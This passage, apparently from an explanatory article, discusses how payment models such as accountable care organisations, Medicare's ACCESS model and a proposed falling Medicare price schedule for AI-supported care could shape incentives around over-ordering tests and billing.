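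Such a test would constrain developers only if buyers cared about the result, and a hospital that earns money from each medical test may prefer the system that orders more. Accountable care organisations have more reason to care, because these groups of doctors and hospitals can keep part of the savings when their patients' total costs stay below a target. In Axios' *Future of Health Care*, Kocher predicts that such payment models will drive the adoption of AI. Pearson says these organisations have so far been slower to adopt it than she would have expected, because they are not convinced by the evidence that it improves outcomes and lowers total costs. Published figures on over-ordering would help to provide more convincing evidence.

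Changing how Medicare pays would affect more of the health system, because the change would apply to every doctor, hospital or company seeking Medicare payment. Medicare's new ACCESS model pays technology companies directly for managing chronic disease if patients reach set outcomes. AEI instead proposes that employers and Medicare let people who choose cheaper, good-quality care keep part of the savings, so that providers who use AI to cut costs would gain patients.

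The most detailed proposal comes from Chris Altchek, who founded and runs Cadence, and Adam Boehler, managing partner of the health care investment firm Rubicon Founders. Both would profit from AI care. In *We run AI care companies. Medicare should cut our prices* (Altchek, 2026), they ask Medicare to publish a five-year price schedule for AI-supported care, with prices falling every year. Providers would receive a monthly fee for a chronic disease or a flat fee for a simple problem, and 20% of the payment would depend on results such as fewer hospital stays. Independent assessors would test clinical AI for safety and effectiveness. The scheme would begin with heart failure, which affects more than seven million Americans.

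Altchek and Boehler openly state their interest, and their offer is less of a sacrifice than the title suggests. Companies would get a predictable contract and keep whatever they saved by cutting costs faster than the price fell. Suppose a company receives $100 a month per patient and spends $90. If the price falls by 5% a year and its costs fall by 10%, then in the fifth year it receives about $81 and spends about $59, so its profit rises from $10 to $22. Medicare would pay 19% less, so both could gain if patients received equally good care.

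A fixed fee would discourage unnecessary tests only if it covered them. If a company received a flat fee for an online visit but a laboratory billed Medicare separately for a blood panel, the company would lose nothing by recommending one. If the fee did cover tests, the company would have a reason to skip useful ones. Tying payment to hospital stays offers some protection against this in heart failure, where worsening disease often leads to a stay within months. It offers much less for a patient with a minor complaint and a small chance of cancer.

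Fixed fees would not solve the billing problem either. Altchek and Boehler want the monthly fee to rise with the complexity of the patient, so that companies don't avoid sick people. Medicare already adjusts its monthly payments to private Medicare Advantage plans this way, and AEI expects those plans to use AI to make their members look sicker on paper.
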